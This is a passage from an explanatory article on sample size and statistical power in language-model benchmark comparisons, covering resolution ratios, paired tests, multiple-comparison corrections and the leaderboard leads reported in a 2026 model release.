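Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes 2 × 7.85 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8, or 9 runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The calculation is equivalent to setting ω² to zero in Miller's formula and solving for K. The standard deviation measures how much a score varies on the same 500 tasks, so the calculation leaves out variation from using different tasks.

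An evaluator can legitimately leave out question variance when only the tasks in the eval matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. A company choosing an agent to fix a specific list of bugs can also leave it out, but has to include it to judge which agent will fix more of next year's bugs.

How much this changes the result depends on how similar the agents are. In Wang's comparison of two training runs, the standard error due to the questions was a sixth of that due to the answers. At that ratio, including the error due to the questions would raise the minimum detectable effect with nine runs from 2.0 to 2.2 points. At a ratio of one half, near the upper end of what Wang typically found on MATH500, the minimum detectable effect would rise to 3.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 3.0.

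Keller and colleagues call performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

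An evaluator could object that generalized accuracy refers to a population that nobody has defined. The SWE-bench Verified tasks are not a random sample of all software problems, and tasks from 12 repositories may not represent other software well. Treating the tasks as fixed does not solve this problem if the evaluator still makes claims about general coding ability. Unrepresentative tasks add an error that Miller's formula does not include, so for such claims the sample size it gives is better read as a minimum.

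## Published rankings tested against benchmark size, 2026

Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a chosen size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, did the same kind of calculation for the observed gaps between models on two public leaderboards, then divided each benchmark's actual number of questions by the number required. The result is the resolution ratio. If it is below 1, Kotawala calls the pair of models unresolved, meaning that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power at the 5% level.

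### Close pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The first data set comes from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models. Kotawala used the question-by-question results of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, giving ten pairs of models per task and 40 in all. Eleven pairs were unresolved: all seven within 2 points of each other, and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points apart. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved.

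The share of 11 in 40 depends on the choice of models, since five models of very different ability would have produced few close pairs. The smallest gap each task can detect is more informative, and it can be calculated from Kotawala's counts of the questions that only one model in a pair got right. ARC-Challenge, a school science test, has 1,172 questions, and Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, has 1,267. For the six close pairs on these two tasks, the minimum detectable effect was between 2.9 and 3.4 points. Miller's estimate that about 1,000 questions can detect a 3-point gap is roughly right for these comparisons. Software usually scores such tests by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, so there is no answer variance, as Miller's example assumed.

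Kotawala also checked whether the prescribed sample sizes give the intended power. For three pairs with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the required size from the real results and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of samples. With 20% fewer questions the rate fell to about 70%, and with 20% more it rose to about 88%. The samples came from the same results used to calculate the required size, so the check supports the bell-curve approximation but does not show that a planner could have predicted the variances beforehand.

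### Unresolved does not mean equal

On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, Gemma-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The lead is 1.97 standard errors, just enough for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.049), although an exact version of the test gives p = 0.054. Detecting a true gap of this size 80% of the time would take 20,255 questions. HellaSwag has about half that many, so the pair is unresolved even though the first test finds a significant difference.

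Kotawala acknowledges that the resolution ratio contains no more information about a pair than the p-value does. The ratio is the observed gap in standard errors, squared and divided by 7.85. A pair counts as resolved when the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which means a p-value below about 0.005, so the label works like a stricter significance test.

But 2.80 standard errors is a planning threshold for the true gap. If the true gap is exactly that large, the observed gap falls below the threshold in half of all draws, and the pair counts as unresolved even though the benchmark has the intended 80% power. A benchmark's designer can avoid this problem by choosing the smallest gap worth detecting before seeing any scores. Kotawala treats this use of the formula separately.

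The required number of questions is also unstable when the observed gap is close to zero. On Winogrande, Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 121 questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong, and Llama solved 120 that Mistral got wrong. Under the formula, detecting this gap requires 2.4 million questions. One more correct answer from Llama would have made the gap zero and the required number infinite.

### Neighbours on MMLU-Pro

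MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala compared each pair of adjacently ranked models among the top ten on version 2 of the leaderboard. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved. The gap between the models ranked eighth and ninth, one of these four pairs, was nevertheless significant (p = 0.007).

The benchmark can detect smaller gaps between two models when their results are more similar. The models ranked third and fourth are close relatives, and there were only 52 questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The minimum detectable effect for this pair is 0.17 points, which is larger than the observed gap of 0.10 points. For the models ranked fifth and sixth, there were 3,134 such questions. Their minimum detectable effect is 1.3 points, and the benchmark detected their gap of 1.9 points.

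The number of unresolved pairs rises to six when Kotawala treats the subjects as clusters. This adjustment multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of questions per subject, about 859, and ICC is the correlation between the score differences on questions in the same subject. With clusters this large, even a weak correlation greatly increases the required number. The models ranked fourth and fifth are 6.6 points apart, and detecting that gap would take 433 independent questions. Because the lead comes mainly from certain subjects, the correlation is 0.036 and the required number rises to 13,621. The gap is still significant, at about 2.6 clustered standard errors.

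Someone interested only in these 14 subjects can leave the adjustment out. The adjusted result also depends on how the analyst groups the questions. When Kotawala split each subject in half, five pairs were unresolved, and with random groups the count went back to four. Grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved, but that analysis had only four groups, which Kotawala formed from the same models' scores.

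A smaller test in May 2026 used more recent models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Kotawala gave them a random sample of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, then dropped every question on which any of the four returned an error, which left 1,350. The 2.8-point gap between DeepSeek and Llama was unresolved. Given the observed level of agreement between the two, about 2,600 questions would be enough to detect that gap whatever the models' accuracy, so the original sample would have been large enough.

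### Miller's formula already includes pairing

Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but Miller states just before giving it that it assumes a paired analysis, and its ω² subtracts the covariance between the two models. For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question, the variances in Miller's formula add up to the paired variance that Kotawala uses, so the two formulas give the same number of questions. Kotawala reports that a paired calculation reduces the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 on the 40 leaderboard pairs, but that reduction is relative to a different, unpaired formula.

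A related mistake is easy to make with general-purpose power calculators, most of which assume separate samples. Kotawala gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their answers. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028. The common tools G*Power and pwr, an R package, give 736 per group. Multiplying this figure by one minus the correlation to account for pairing gives 515, about half the correct number. The per-group figure reflects the variance of only one model's score, but the difference depends on the variance of both. Kotawala doesn't claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

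### Comparing many models at once

A ranking of four models implies six pairwise comparisons, each of which can produce a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. When each pair was tested at the usual 5% significance level, at least one pair differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 simulations. The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

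The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. In the simulation it reduced the rate of false claims to 4.2%. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. For 40 comparisons, each test must use a level of 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. To keep 80% power for each comparison, the number of questions must increase by a factor of

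(3.23 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.1.

This correction raises the number of unresolved pairs among Kotawala's 40 from 11 to 14. The number of questions needed grows slowly as the ranking gets longer. Six comparisons need about 1.5 times as many questions as one, and 45 need about 2.1 times as many.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards. The paired standard error was about 1.3 points, so the test could reliably detect a gap of 3.6 points for a single comparison, or 4.8 points after correcting for all 15, which is nearly the gap between the best and worst models. A single test of whether all six models were equal gave p = 0.0005, strong evidence that they were not all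 equal, even though most pairs could not be separated.

In *evalci*, a paper presenting a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) examined nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's Llama 3 report. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs: GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B's over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over GPT-4o (0.8).

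Chandrahas had only the overall scores and had to use an unpaired test, so three is an upper limit on the number of gaps that are not significant. All three narrowly missed the threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Wang's rule that the paired variance is about p(1 − p) implies that pairing halves the variance. If it does, the three gaps become 3.1 to 3.4 standard errors, and all would be significant after the same correction. The evidence that the ranking lacks statistical support is therefore weak. The table also does not show whether all nine models were tested under the same conditions, which matters for leads of about a point.

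A correction is needed when someone makes claims about a whole ranking or picks out the most striking gaps after seeing the results. A company that decides in advance to compare one new model with its current one is making a single comparison, so it can use the ordinary formula.

An evaluator who adds questions gradually and may stop early, like the experimenters in Miller's A/B tests, needs a different adjustment. Kotawala uses a threshold that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. At the size of MMLU-Pro, this threshold requires about 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

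### What well-known benchmarks can detect

The table gives minimum detectable effects at 80% power for one answer per question, using the p(1 − p) rule. The accuracies are illustrative, and the last column applies the Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. The Terminal-Bench row shows the values for exactly 100 tasks as lower limits.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Accuracy of both models | Detectable gap, one comparison (points) | Detectable gap, 40 comparisons (points) |
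|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | fewer than 100 | 80% | over 11.2 | over 16.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The rule corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers. Four of Kotawala's nine MMLU-Pro pairs had correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. The other five had correlations of 0.75 or more, and at correlations that high the detectable gaps are smaller than in the table.

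Developers have partly switched to other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0, but none on HumanEval, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified or MMLU-Pro. The Terminal-Bench row applies to version 4.0 only if that version also has fewer than 100 tasks.

### Leads in a November 2026 release

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it published a comparison with rival models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines of scores and found that one of the two new models led on 13. This count treats narrow and wide leads the same. It also gives Anthropic two chances to lead wherever it tested both models. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

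The next table shows how many tasks some of these leads would require. It assumes that each score is a pass rate from one attempt per task and that the p(1 − p) rule holds. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, and FrontierSWE v2 also tests coding.

| Test | Leader | Rival | Gap (points) | Tasks for the observed gap to be significant | Tasks to detect a true gap of this size with 80% power |
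|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2, 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | 6.3 | 240 | 490 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2, 49.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 41.1% | 8.0 | 150 | 300 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | 4.4 | 430 | 890 |
| Business automation | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Fable 5.2, 51.4% | 2.5 | 1,530 | 3,130 |

Detecting Carbon's lead in business automation therefore takes about six times as many tasks as detecting Fable's lead over Astra on FrontierCode. Repeated attempts at each task would reduce these numbers, but computing costs limit how many attempts an evaluator can make. Franzen reports that a FrontierCode task cost $6.72 on average with Fable at its High effort setting and $44.70 at Max. One attempt at each of 490 tasks would cost about $3,300 at High and $22,000 at Max.

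More tasks would not remove differences in how the models were tested. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium, so the 8-point gap may partly reflect this difference in effort. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, the laboratories used different tasks, which makes a paired analysis impossible.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) describes a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with identical weights. Anthropic attributed the difference in a footnote to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. On 100 tasks with one attempt each and an accuracy of 80%, the threshold for significance is 7.8 points, so chance alone could easily produce such a gap. Counting the tasks on which the safeguards intervened would test Anthropic's explanation more directly.

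In its September system card, Anthropic does describe Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". Anthropic developed both models, so it can compare their answers question by question. For other developers' models, it generally takes scores from their published results or from public leaderboards. A paired analysis is possible only if the developer or leaderboard publishes the result for each question, as Kotawala recommends. With only overall scores, the analyst must use an unpaired test, which would need about 980 tasks instead of 490 to detect Fable's 6.3-point lead over Astra.
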